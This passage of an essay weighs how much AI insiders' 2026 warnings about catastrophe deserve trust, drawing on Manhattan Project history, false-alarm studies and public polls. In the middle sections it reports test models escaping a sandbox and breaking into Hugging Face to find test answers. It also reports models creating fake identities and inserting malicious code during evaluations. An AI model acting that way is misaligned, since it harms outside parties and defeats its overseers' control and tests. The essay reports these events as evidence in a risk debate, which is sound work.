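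Nobody could have calculated *e* or *q* in 1945, and the numbers above are only illustrative. We also can't learn much about how good the decision was from the world's survival, because nobody would be around to discuss it if the physicists had been wrong.

### Estimates of the risk from AI

No accepted model calculates the probability of catastrophe from measurements of AI systems. The published figures are personal judgements. In September 2026, the head of alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means getting AI to do what people intend) put the odds of AI killing humanity within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He gave this estimate after a colleague resigned with a public warning. In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an extremely powerful AI would escape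 human control.

Breit's group could redo the ignition calculation and see whether they got the same answer. Nobody can check a personal estimate this way, because most of the reasoning behind it is in someone's head. Two people who both say 10% may be thinking of different events, or may have reached the number for incompatible reasons. The figure still carries some information, since the person giving it may have seen relevant evidence, but it isn't comparable to a safety factor.

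A personal estimate can also reflect uncertainty more accurately, because it is supposed to include the chance of being wrong. Someone who relies on a single argument still has to add that chance. Suppose an argument implies that catastrophe is 99% likely, and a reader thinks the argument has a 60% chance of being sound and would put the risk at 5% if it is unsound. The reader should put the overall risk at about 61%. If a sceptic's argument instead implies a risk of one in a million, and the reader is 95% sure of it but would otherwise say 5%, the overall risk should be about 0.25%, which is 2,500 times what the argument implies. Doubt about arguments therefore makes it harder to call the harm near-certain, as premise 4 requires, and also harder to dismiss it.

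### Two views of the episode

Ord thinks it was great that the project took Teller's worry seriously, and there is a lot to admire. Teller raised a danger that could have ended a project he wanted to succeed. Oppenheimer reported it to his superior at once, and some of the best physicists in the world tried to work out whether it was real. They and their successors checked again when bombs got bigger, which Bethe had called "absolutely essential" in 1946.

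But a few people decided for everyone else, and wartime secrecy meant that no outsider reviewed their calculations before the test. Ord notes that an ordinary academic paper gets more external review. The physicists also had reasons to want a reassuring answer, since their country was at war and they thought Germany might get the bomb first. According to *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction*, there is no record that they ever told an American president about the risk. In Germany, a similar question did reach Hitler. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had not been able to assure him that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted".

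The physicists could not ask the public because their work was secret, but secrecy is a weaker excuse than it seems. If Teller had been right, a test by either side would have killed everyone, so the Allies would have had a strong reason to warn the Germans.

In March 1946, before naval tests that were to include an underwater explosion, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He was worried partly about what the public would do to science if it learned that scientists had been careless. Bethe's article appeared that same month, so other physicists could at least check its argument for mistakes.

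The Manhattan Project could have checked the calculation better, even in wartime. Ord suggests having one group make the strongest case against going ahead and a separate group analyse the problem without seeing the first answer. The project was already paying for several rival methods of separating uranium, and a few more theorists would have cost almost nothing by comparison.

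## How much weight an insider's warning deserves

Very few people could have redone the calculation of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, just as very few can now examine a frontier lab's unreleased models. Everyone else has to decide how much to trust the people who can. Under Premise 3, they should treat insiders' warnings as good evidence.

### When a warning is evidence

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some new technology is dangerous. If it is, there is an 80% chance that people building it will say so. How worried the reader should be after hearing a warning depends on how likely they were to hear one anyway:

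| Chance of a warning if there is no danger | Chance of danger after hearing one |
|---|---|
| 80% | 10% |
| 40% | 18% |
| 8% | 53% |
| 1% | 90% |

In the third row, 1,000 such technologies would include 100 dangerous ones, which would produce 80 warnings, and 900 safe ones, which would produce 72, so 80 of the 152 warnings would be right. In the first row, people warn about safe technologies as often as about dangerous ones, so a warning is not evidence of danger, even if everyone who gives it is sincere.

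Insiders may have private information, technical skill and a personal stake, and each affects the weight of their warning differently. Private information, such as secret test results, strengthens a warning if a safe technology would be unlikely to produce those results, and judging that takes technical skill. People can easily have one without the other. Frisch and Peierls had hardly any secret information, but they had the skill to calculate that a bomb needed only a little uranium-235, which others had missed. Groves had more information than almost anyone, but his forecast of when the Soviets would have their first bomb was off by more than ten years.

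A personal stake can make an insider's warning more or less credible. Someone who profits when people think a technology is powerful has a reason to exaggerate, which makes false alarms more likely. A warning is more credible from someone who could lose a job or a lot of money by speaking, because they have a reason to keep quiet unless they are worried. Many AI researchers are in both positions, because they own shares in companies that might gain from seeming powerful and lose from seeming unsafe.

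### The warnings of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI then improving faster than anyone can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" the most advanced automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They worried that no company or country would slow down alone, and that nobody currently has the means to slow everyone down together.

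GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The statement's website later showed 1,171, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days after that. Signatories include Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Two signatories compared AI to nuclear physics in their comments. One, Leo Gao of OpenAI, likened AI that builds better AI to a runaway chain reaction.

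In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter by the first evening. Many of the others had probably not yet decided or even seen it, so a missing signature doesn't necessarily mean disagreement. The signatories include recruiters and sales staff, who may hear a lot inside the company but usually can't judge whether a model is dangerous. Mowshowitz points out that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed.

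The number of signatures also matters less than it seems to, because the signatories are no more independent of one another than the Manhattan Project's forecasters were, and they could see who else had signed. If each signature independently doubled the odds that the danger is real, ten would multiply those odds by about a thousand, and more than a thousand would leave no doubt. Without that independence, the thousandth signature is evidence that the view is common but adds almost nothing to the evidence that it is correct.

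The wording also limits what anyone can conclude from the statement. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, welcomed the statement but called it "softpedaling". He said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, someone would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by saying that the bridge could greatly improve commutes. Mowshowitz replies that stronger wording would have lost many signatures. Both are probably right. The statement is good evidence that many insiders think AI could get out of control, but readers can infer very little from it about how likely those insiders think that is.

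Jacob Coxon, one of the signatories, was much blunter when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI (Huamani, 2026), and he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives and senior researchers choose calmer words for the press than they use in private.

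Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, gave the estimate of over 10% cited in the discussion of the ignition calculation. He replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". A colleague said that Anthropic's more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

Coxon made one claim about what his colleagues believe and another about what AI might do. He was well placed to know what his colleagues believe, and current employees confirmed it even though they had an obvious reason not to embarrass their employer. His access to Anthropic's offices helps much less with predicting what AI might do, because the people there also have to guess what AI will be like in 2030.

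In November, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. She had more than two dozen sources, some of whom thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. The sources are a tiny share of roughly 16,000 staff, and worried employees are presumably more likely to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell how many employees share their concerns. But the sources were describing models that already exist, the subject insiders know most about.

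### What the labs can see

Frontier labs see their models before anyone else does, and some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using it heavily for coding and other work, and the company had no plans to release it. Outsiders who judged AI by the products on sale were therefore judging an older generation of models.

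The incident that preceded *Pacing the Frontier* also involved a model the public had never heard of. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its new GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype in a closed environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the models found an unknown security hole, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

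OpenAI had the models and the records of what they did, yet Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It had stopped the intrusion and told the police days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. So a lab can have better information than anyone else and still miss something important its own models are doing.

Outsiders can check some of what insiders say without trusting them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that sells no models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models while testing their hacking skills. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the models tried to create fake identities online and to insert malicious code into a public software project.

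When insiders warn that current models sometimes break out of the limits people set for them, outsiders have good reason to believe it. Private information supports a warning about extinction less directly. It can show that control is failing in small ways and that models are improving quickly, but someone still has to argue that this will lead to a model that escapes for good and kills people. Outsiders can read that argument as well as insiders can. If governments want to rely less on testimony about unreleased models, the obvious remedy is to have more outside testers examine those models.

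### Warnings as marketing

AI companies may have other reasons to say that AI is dangerous. Telling investors that a product could threaten civilisation also tells them that it is extremely powerful. Companies might also want regulations that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and a coordinated slowdown could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it starts. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes a fortnight in which both companies published warnings that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

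This is a good reason to discount what companies say about themselves, but it doesn't explain everything they said in 2026. OpenAI wants businesses to give its agents access to their computer systems, and admitting that its agents broke into another company's systems was unlikely to help it win them as customers. Sam Altman also said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

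In August OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, usually the more cautious company, which said it didn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. Delays cost money, so OpenAI seems to have meant its warning. But by 1 September it was saying that Astra would soon be widely available, with its most powerful hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that both companies were trying to reassure governments and investors before their share sales, and a delay of a few weeks might have been a cheap way to do that.

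The timing of the warnings doesn't settle the matter either. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes a round of warnings in February that followed evidence that new models could build complex products and then improve their own work. *Pacing the Frontier* followed the Hugging Face break-in. We would expect this timing if people were reacting to evidence. But the labs released models and raised money so often in 2026 that almost any warning came shortly before or after a launch or funding round, so the timing also fits a commercial motive.

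Coxon's resignation is harder to explain as marketing. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026) reports him saying that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, but attention is probably not why he gave up shares in a company that is about to go public. He almost certainly believed what he said, as Szilard presumably did when he petitioned against the use of the bomb in 1945.

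Signing *Pacing the Frontier* was much less risky because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories still withheld their names, so some may have feared consequences.

Financial interests more often lead companies to deny danger than to advertise it. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, cite leaked documents showing that some industries recruited respected scientists to dispute any risk from their products, whether or not the risk was real. The marketing explanation therefore assumes that AI is an unusual product, one that customers want more when its makers say it might be uncontrollable. That might be true of investors who care mainly about power, but it is less plausible for a bank deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its accounts.

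### Who chooses to work on AI

Even if everyone is honest, frontier labs could have many worried employees for reasons unrelated to what they learn there. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to want to work on it. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 qualified people think AI might be catastrophic, and that half of them join a lab to make AI safer. If only 5% of the others join, the labs end up with 250 employees who are worried and 475 who aren't. About a third of the staff would then be worried on their first day, compared with 5% of the people they were drawn from.

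Anthropic's founders set out to make AI safe, and much of the company's thinking came from people who already feared a catastrophe, so it makes sense that its staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* at about five times the rate of Google DeepMind's. But some people refuse to work at a frontier lab because they fear a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are about as worried as anyone, want the labs to stop. We therefore can't tell by reasoning alone how far lab staff differ from AI experts in general.

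Changes of mind are better evidence, because the choice of job can't explain why someone already at a lab becomes more worried. Altman had been a leading advocate of faster AI development, but after the Hugging Face break-in he said the world might have to pace it. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who signed the statement, wrote that the recent pace had been "a shock", even after three years of testing what AI can do.

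People change their minds in the other direction too. A researcher at a large AI company told the science writer Tom Chivers in 2025 that language models had made him much less worried about AI turning on people and more worried about people misusing it. Citing only people who changed their minds in one direction would repeat the mistake of citing only warnings that came true. Surveying lab staff about how worried they were when they joined and how worried they are now would be more informative than another open letter.

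### When experts disagree

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio think AI might cause human extinction. LeCun has called the idea "preposterously ridiculous", and he has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because they understand too little about the physical world. He has a stake as well, having run AI research at Meta for years before leaving in late 2025 to start a company pursuing a different approach to AI.

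The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed sceptical case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, but they expect this to take decades because organisations are slow to change how they work, especially where mistakes could hurt people. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that even a very capable system can do only what its access to money, machines and other systems allows. They expect familiar methods such as monitoring, audits and limits on access to keep AI under control.

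Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform hospitals within a few years, but a weaker reason to doubt the insiders' main worry, automated AI research, because a lab can start using a new model the day it finishes training. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's limits on access failed, as the insiders feared, but Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intruder, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope.

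Chivers thinks disagreement among experts is itself a reason to worry. In UnHerd, he argues that people today choosing between Hinton and LeCun should be as uncertain and scared as a 1930s layperson choosing between Soddy and Rutherford. He thinks we will most likely survive and that AI's effects will mostly be good, but that anyone who is sure of this is overconfident, as Rutherford was.

The philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A reader might think LeCun is 90% likely to be right that there is no risk, and put the risk at 10% if he is wrong. That still makes the overall risk 1%, and few people would board an aeroplane with a 1% chance of crashing.

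Eminent people believe all sorts of things. Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, kept insisting that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer after careful trials had found no benefit. One famous name on each side isn't enough to make a question open. It also matters how many experts are on each side, whether they have studied the question, and how good their reasons are. By these standards, the question about AI is much more clearly open than the one about vitamin C, because the most accomplished people in the field disagree, as do many who work on the systems in question.

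But the same disagreement counts against premise 4, which requires the harm to be near-certain. If the evidence were that clear, it would probably have convinced LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor, who have looked at it.

### How often warnings prove right

None of this gives a base rate for such warnings. One of the few systematic attempts to count false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's chapter, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They were answering critics who say that governments which regulate before the evidence is complete will often regulate harmless things. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called a false alarm, ended up with 88, and checked the science on each. Adding up their verdicts case by case gives:

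| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Government never regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that governments ignored. But their count of four false alarms in 88 cases isn't the rate at which warnings fail, because a few books, mostly by critics of regulation, supplied most of the cases. The list therefore leaves out warnings that no one now disputes, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, and warnings that people forgot before anyone could write a book about them.

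The definition of a false alarm also excludes many cases. A government had to have acted on the alarm, which rules out the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, one of the best-known false alarms of recent decades. Scientists also had to be highly confident that there was no danger, which is difficult to show. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to an earlier version of the study, Cox (2007) objects that the study's criteria could label even a nonexistent risk as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as the truth. One of the 28 "real risks" is monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American regulators class as generally safe.

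The share of warnings that were right depends heavily on how we count. If we include only the real risks and the four official false alarms, it is 88%. It falls to 65% if we also count the 11 unregulated cases as false, and to 37% if all the unsettled cases prove false too. These figures cover only warnings that somebody had already called false. Most were about chemicals, food and medicine, and many came from regulators, doctors or campaigners, so they are weak evidence about warnings from the people who build a technology.

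The 1976 swine flu scare is a closer match for the trust that premise 3 places in experts. That January, a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. Specialists had several reasons to expect an epidemic. One theory was that major flu epidemics came every 11 years, which pointed to 1977, and another was that dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years. As far as they knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

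President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had the vaccine, some of them died because of it, and the epidemic never came. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger, but the minutes show no real discussion of this. Hansen and Tickner think vaccinating everyone was still defensible given what was at stake. But the specialists, who had the best information available and mostly agreed with one another, were wrong partly because they relied on the same mistaken theories.

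Biologists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, gave a warning even closer to the one from AI researchers. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. They feared that altered bacteria might escape from a lab and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under strict precautions.

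No known epidemic has come from such an experiment. The precautions are the usual explanation, but a weak one, because the US government relaxed most of them within a few years and biologists went on to do an enormous number of these experiments. The danger was much smaller than the biologists had feared. Yet they had the technical skill, knew the work better than anyone, and were delaying their own research, so by almost any test of credibility the public should have believed them.

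The biologists had said only that the experiments might be dangerous and that they needed time to find out. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* said something similar about AI. But while the biologists postponed the experiments that worried them until they had looked into the risks, the frontier labs have mostly kept building stronger models.

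## Whether the public ignores the danger

Premise 3 also claims that the public gives insiders' warnings too little weight. People who make this complaint can mean any of four things:

- The public has not heard the warning.
- People have heard it but don't believe it.
- They believe it but rank it below other problems.
- They believe it and leave it to somebody else.

Of the reasons people ignore a warning, only disbelief is a mistake about how likely the harm is. Someone who believes the warning and leaves the matter to the government may judge that likelihood correctly. More publicity would help people who haven't heard the warning but would do little for those who think the problem is out of their hands.

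### The bomb after Hiroshima

The atomic bomb was kept secret until August 1945, so the American public had no warning to ignore. A committee of the Social Science Research Council organised surveys of what Americans thought about the bomb in June and August 1946, before and after the navy's atomic tests at Bikini. *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947) reports the results in full, and *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* (Cottrell and Eberhart, 1948) is a short book that draws on the committee's work.

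The most revealing evidence comes from intensive interviews in which people explained their answers. Eberhart (1947) summarised the interviews for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. About one person in 14 had no radio and read no newspaper or magazine, yet 98% had heard of the bomb, including some who had never heard of the United Nations. Hardly anyone doubted its power, and only about 1% said people exaggerated the danger.

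Most people also accepted that the American monopoly wouldn't last. When interviewers asked how long other countries would need to make a bomb, at least a quarter couldn't say. Only 2% said "never", and 5% said ten years or "a long time". Most of the others expected it fairly soon. So the public judged this better than Groves, who had predicted 15 to 20 years, and much better than Truman, who thought the Soviets would never build a bomb. Eberhart infers that experts' estimates had reached a wide audience.

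Many people did disbelieve the experts about whether there could be a defence against the bomb. Lyons reports in *The Gallup Brain* that two months after the war, 53% of Americans thought the country could develop a way to protect itself from atomic bombs, and 22% thought it couldn't. In the 1946 interviews, well over a third expected the United States to have a defence before anyone else had a bomb, and only a quarter agreed with the experts that none existed. This optimism was common even among people who knew a fair amount about world affairs. They reasoned that scientists who could invent the bomb could also invent a defence, but eighty years later no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack.

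The interviewers then asked people how worried they were. Half said not at all, many others said very little, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Of those who weren't worried, one in seven said the reason was that the bomb was no threat to the United States. They made up 7% to 11% of the public, depending on whether people who worried very little count as unworried. Most of the rest accepted that the bomb was dangerous but said that worrying was pointless, that they were too busy, or that dealing with it was a job for the government or the scientists. One person knew that the bomb could wipe out cities but said, "I let the government worry about it." Another, who earned a dollar a bushel picking apples, saw no reason to think about it.

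Polls that asked people to compare problems also suggest that the bomb ranked low. In October 1945 Gallup asked what the country's most important problem would be over the next year. Jobs came first with 42%, while controlling the atomic bomb got 2%, the same as food shortages. The question covered only one year, so someone who expected a Soviet bomb within five years could sensibly have answered "jobs". But in the summer of 1954, a few months after the Castle Bravo test, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer led a poll of 6,500 Americans, and only 8% said they worried most about war and other world problems, according to The Harvard Crimson.

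Americans after the war therefore mostly believed that the bomb was dangerous, but ranked it below other concerns and left the problem to others. It's not obvious that they were wrong, since ordinary people could do very little about Soviet bomb research. But their opinions mattered on one question, whether to put the bomb under international control, and there they often failed to use what they knew. People with an opinion on giving the United Nations control of the bomb were overwhelmingly against it, because they thought it meant giving away the secret. Most of them had just told the interviewer that other countries would have the bomb soon anyway. A third of the public couldn't say what the United Nations was for. The interviews took place the same summer Baruch presented his plan, so a president who wanted to offer the Soviet Union more than the plan did would have had trouble explaining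 it to voters.

Eberhart doubted that repeating the facts would change much. She thought some people took comfort in the bomb's power, reasoning that no government would dare start a war if retaliation were certain, but she suspected that they hoped this more than they believed it. She may have been right, but by 1960 Szilard expected a stalemate for much the same reason, and so far the superpowers have not fought a nuclear war.

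### Worry about AI in 2026

Americans in 2026 are much more worried about AI than Eberhart's interviewees were about the bomb. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys taken that year. He used only surveys that recruited people at random, because online panels that anyone can join sometimes give absurd results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

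In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive. The size of the gap depends on the question. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% chose that answer, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more harm or good in people's daily lives, 55% said harm and 34% said good.

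In September Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Only 2% gave no answer, but people often answer questions about things they have never thought about.

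Roser takes the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That seems right, but "could potentially" covers even small risks. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in 1,000 might well be somewhat concerned, and so might someone who put it at one in three. The poll therefore doesn't show whether the public would put the chance lower than Hubinger's estimate of over 10%. It also came a few weeks after Coxon's resignation, when AI danger was getting heavy news coverage.

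Other polls suggest that worry about extinction has grown, but mostly among liberals. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. People sign up for YouGov's panel, so the exact levels are uncertain, but the method is unlikely to explain a change that large. If people were simply reacting to better AI and more alarming warnings, conservatives should have become more worried too. Some of the increase probably reflects which party people associate with AI.

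Pew Research Center surveys also show that concern doesn't closely follow what AI can do. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT became popular. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, although AI in 2026 can do far more than it could in 2023. Pew's latest survey was in June, before the warnings of the summer and autumn, so this may have changed.

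### Where people rank the danger

People who say they are concerned about extinction may still worry more about other harms from AI. In a Quinnipiac poll of Americans, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. The AI insiders in *Pacing the Frontier* mainly warned about losing control of AI, so the public agrees with them that AI is dangerous but tends to worry about a different danger.

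AI as a whole no longer ranks low among Americans' fears. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in Chapman University's annual survey of fears, Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change, cyberterrorism or running short of money. In 1945, by contrast, almost nobody named the bomb as the country's biggest problem. But the most worried insiders again have other dangers in mind.

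Some critics of the insiders think talk of extinction is harmful because it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring and lending decisions. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether it does in three online experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then said how much various risks concerned them.

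The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. Warnings therefore seem to raise concern, at least for a few minutes, but participants were still much more concerned about immediate harms overall.

The experiments are good evidence that one worry doesn't automatically push out another in a reader's mind, but they can't show what happens over months of coverage. Survey respondents can also worry about as many things as they like, whereas a parliament has limited time and a research funder has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals but says it doesn't settle what happens to funding and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who argue that influential plans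 for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. So the critics could be right about governments even though they seem to be wrong about newspaper readers.

### Leaving it to the government

In 1946 many people left worrying about the bomb to the government, and some of them plainly trusted it to handle the problem. Americans in 2026 want the government to deal with AI but have much less faith in the people who would have to do so. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 65% of those surveyed, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government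 to make keeping AI under human control a priority. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, far more than trusted either one over the other.

The public trusts the leaders of AI companies even less, with 74% reporting little or no trust in them in Quinnipiac's September poll. This distrust counts against the view that people worry about AI because companies advertise how dangerous their products are. It also counts against premise 3, since people may be worried for reasons that have little to do with what insiders say.

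When Quinnipiac also offered several options for how fast American companies should develop AI, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Among Quinnipiac respondents, 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

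These are large majorities, but people give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster. The pollsters mentioned slower development, which most people would hardly notice and many would welcome. They didn't ask whether people would accept a smaller pension because technology shares had fallen, or vote against their usual party. People can agree by 86% to 9% that somebody should regulate AI, and their country can still do nothing if very few of the 86% would change their vote over it. The polls therefore show that Americans aren't indifferent to the danger, but not how much they would give up to avoid it.

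### Experts who worry less than the public

Everything so far compares the public with the most worried insiders, but the public looks too pessimistic next to a wider group of experts. In April 2025 Pew published a comparison of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, all surveyed in the second half of 2024. It found the experts mostly through the programmes of AI conferences.

| | AI experts | US adults |
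|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |

The podcaster Wiblin, who interviewed Pew's Eileen Yam about the results, calls the difference between the public and the experts "night and day". Pew deliberately asks the public simple questions, and Yam told 80,000 Hours that about a fifth of people answer "not sure" to some of them. But this uncertainty can't explain why half the public was more concerned than excited when only 15% of the experts were.

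If these are the insiders, premise 3 gets the public's mistake backwards, because people are ignoring the experts' reassurance rather than discounting their fears. Anyone who thinks the public should defer to experts on AI has to explain why it should defer to lab employees who signed a letter rather than to a thousand conference speakers.

One answer is that the conference speakers were judging whether AI would be good or bad on balance, and an expert can expect it to be good while seeing a serious chance of disaster. Katja Grace led a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. About two thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but the median researcher still gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many people would be frightened by a technology with a 5% chance of killing everyone, even if it would probably turn out very well.

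Another answer is that the groups know about different things. Someone who presents a paper on using AI to read X-rays is an AI expert but may know no more about OpenAI's unreleased models than a newspaper reader does. Lab staff know much more about those models, but they are self-selected. Neither group is neutral, and the comparison with the public depends on which one we use.

### Underestimating what AI can do

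The clearest disagreement between insiders and the public is about how much AI will be able to do. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared a survey of American adults with one of the staff of Anthropic, where the study was done:

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
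| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The second row covers only Americans who have jobs, and the third only those who use AI at work.

According to Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults from an opt-in online panel in August 2026, asking half about 2027 and half about 2030. Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its own staff, drawn from every department. The public could answer "don't know", while staff could only skip a question. The researchers excluded the "don't know" answers, which made up 12% to 21% of the public's responses depending on the question. Including them lowers the share of the public who expect a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%, so the true gap between staff and public is a bit wider than the published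 one.

This comparison is imperfect. Anthropic's staff are unusual even among AI researchers, they own shares in the company, and a panel of people who sign up for online surveys probably knows more about technology than the average American. But details of method can't account for a gap this large. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve.

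Part of the explanation may be what people use AI for. Axios contrasts a typical manager, who uses AI as a better search engine and for help with emails, with an Anthropic employee who spends all day watching it improve. The manager can be right that AI has barely changed their job so far. But the employee is alarmed mostly by how fast AI is improving, which is hard to notice when using it for emails.

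Todd's review found that company leaders' recent forecasts were more accurate than the public's, which is the best evidence that the public is wrong rather than just in disagreement with the staff. The staff's forecasts for 2030 may also prove more accurate than the public's, though the staff could be right about next year and too optimistic about 2030.

Underestimating AI can also look like disbelief in the danger. Suppose two people agree that if superintelligence arrives within ten years, it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. One puts the chance of it arriving by then at 90%, and the other at 30%. Their estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe are therefore 18% and 6%. They will probably argue about how dangerous AI is, even though they disagree only about when it is coming.

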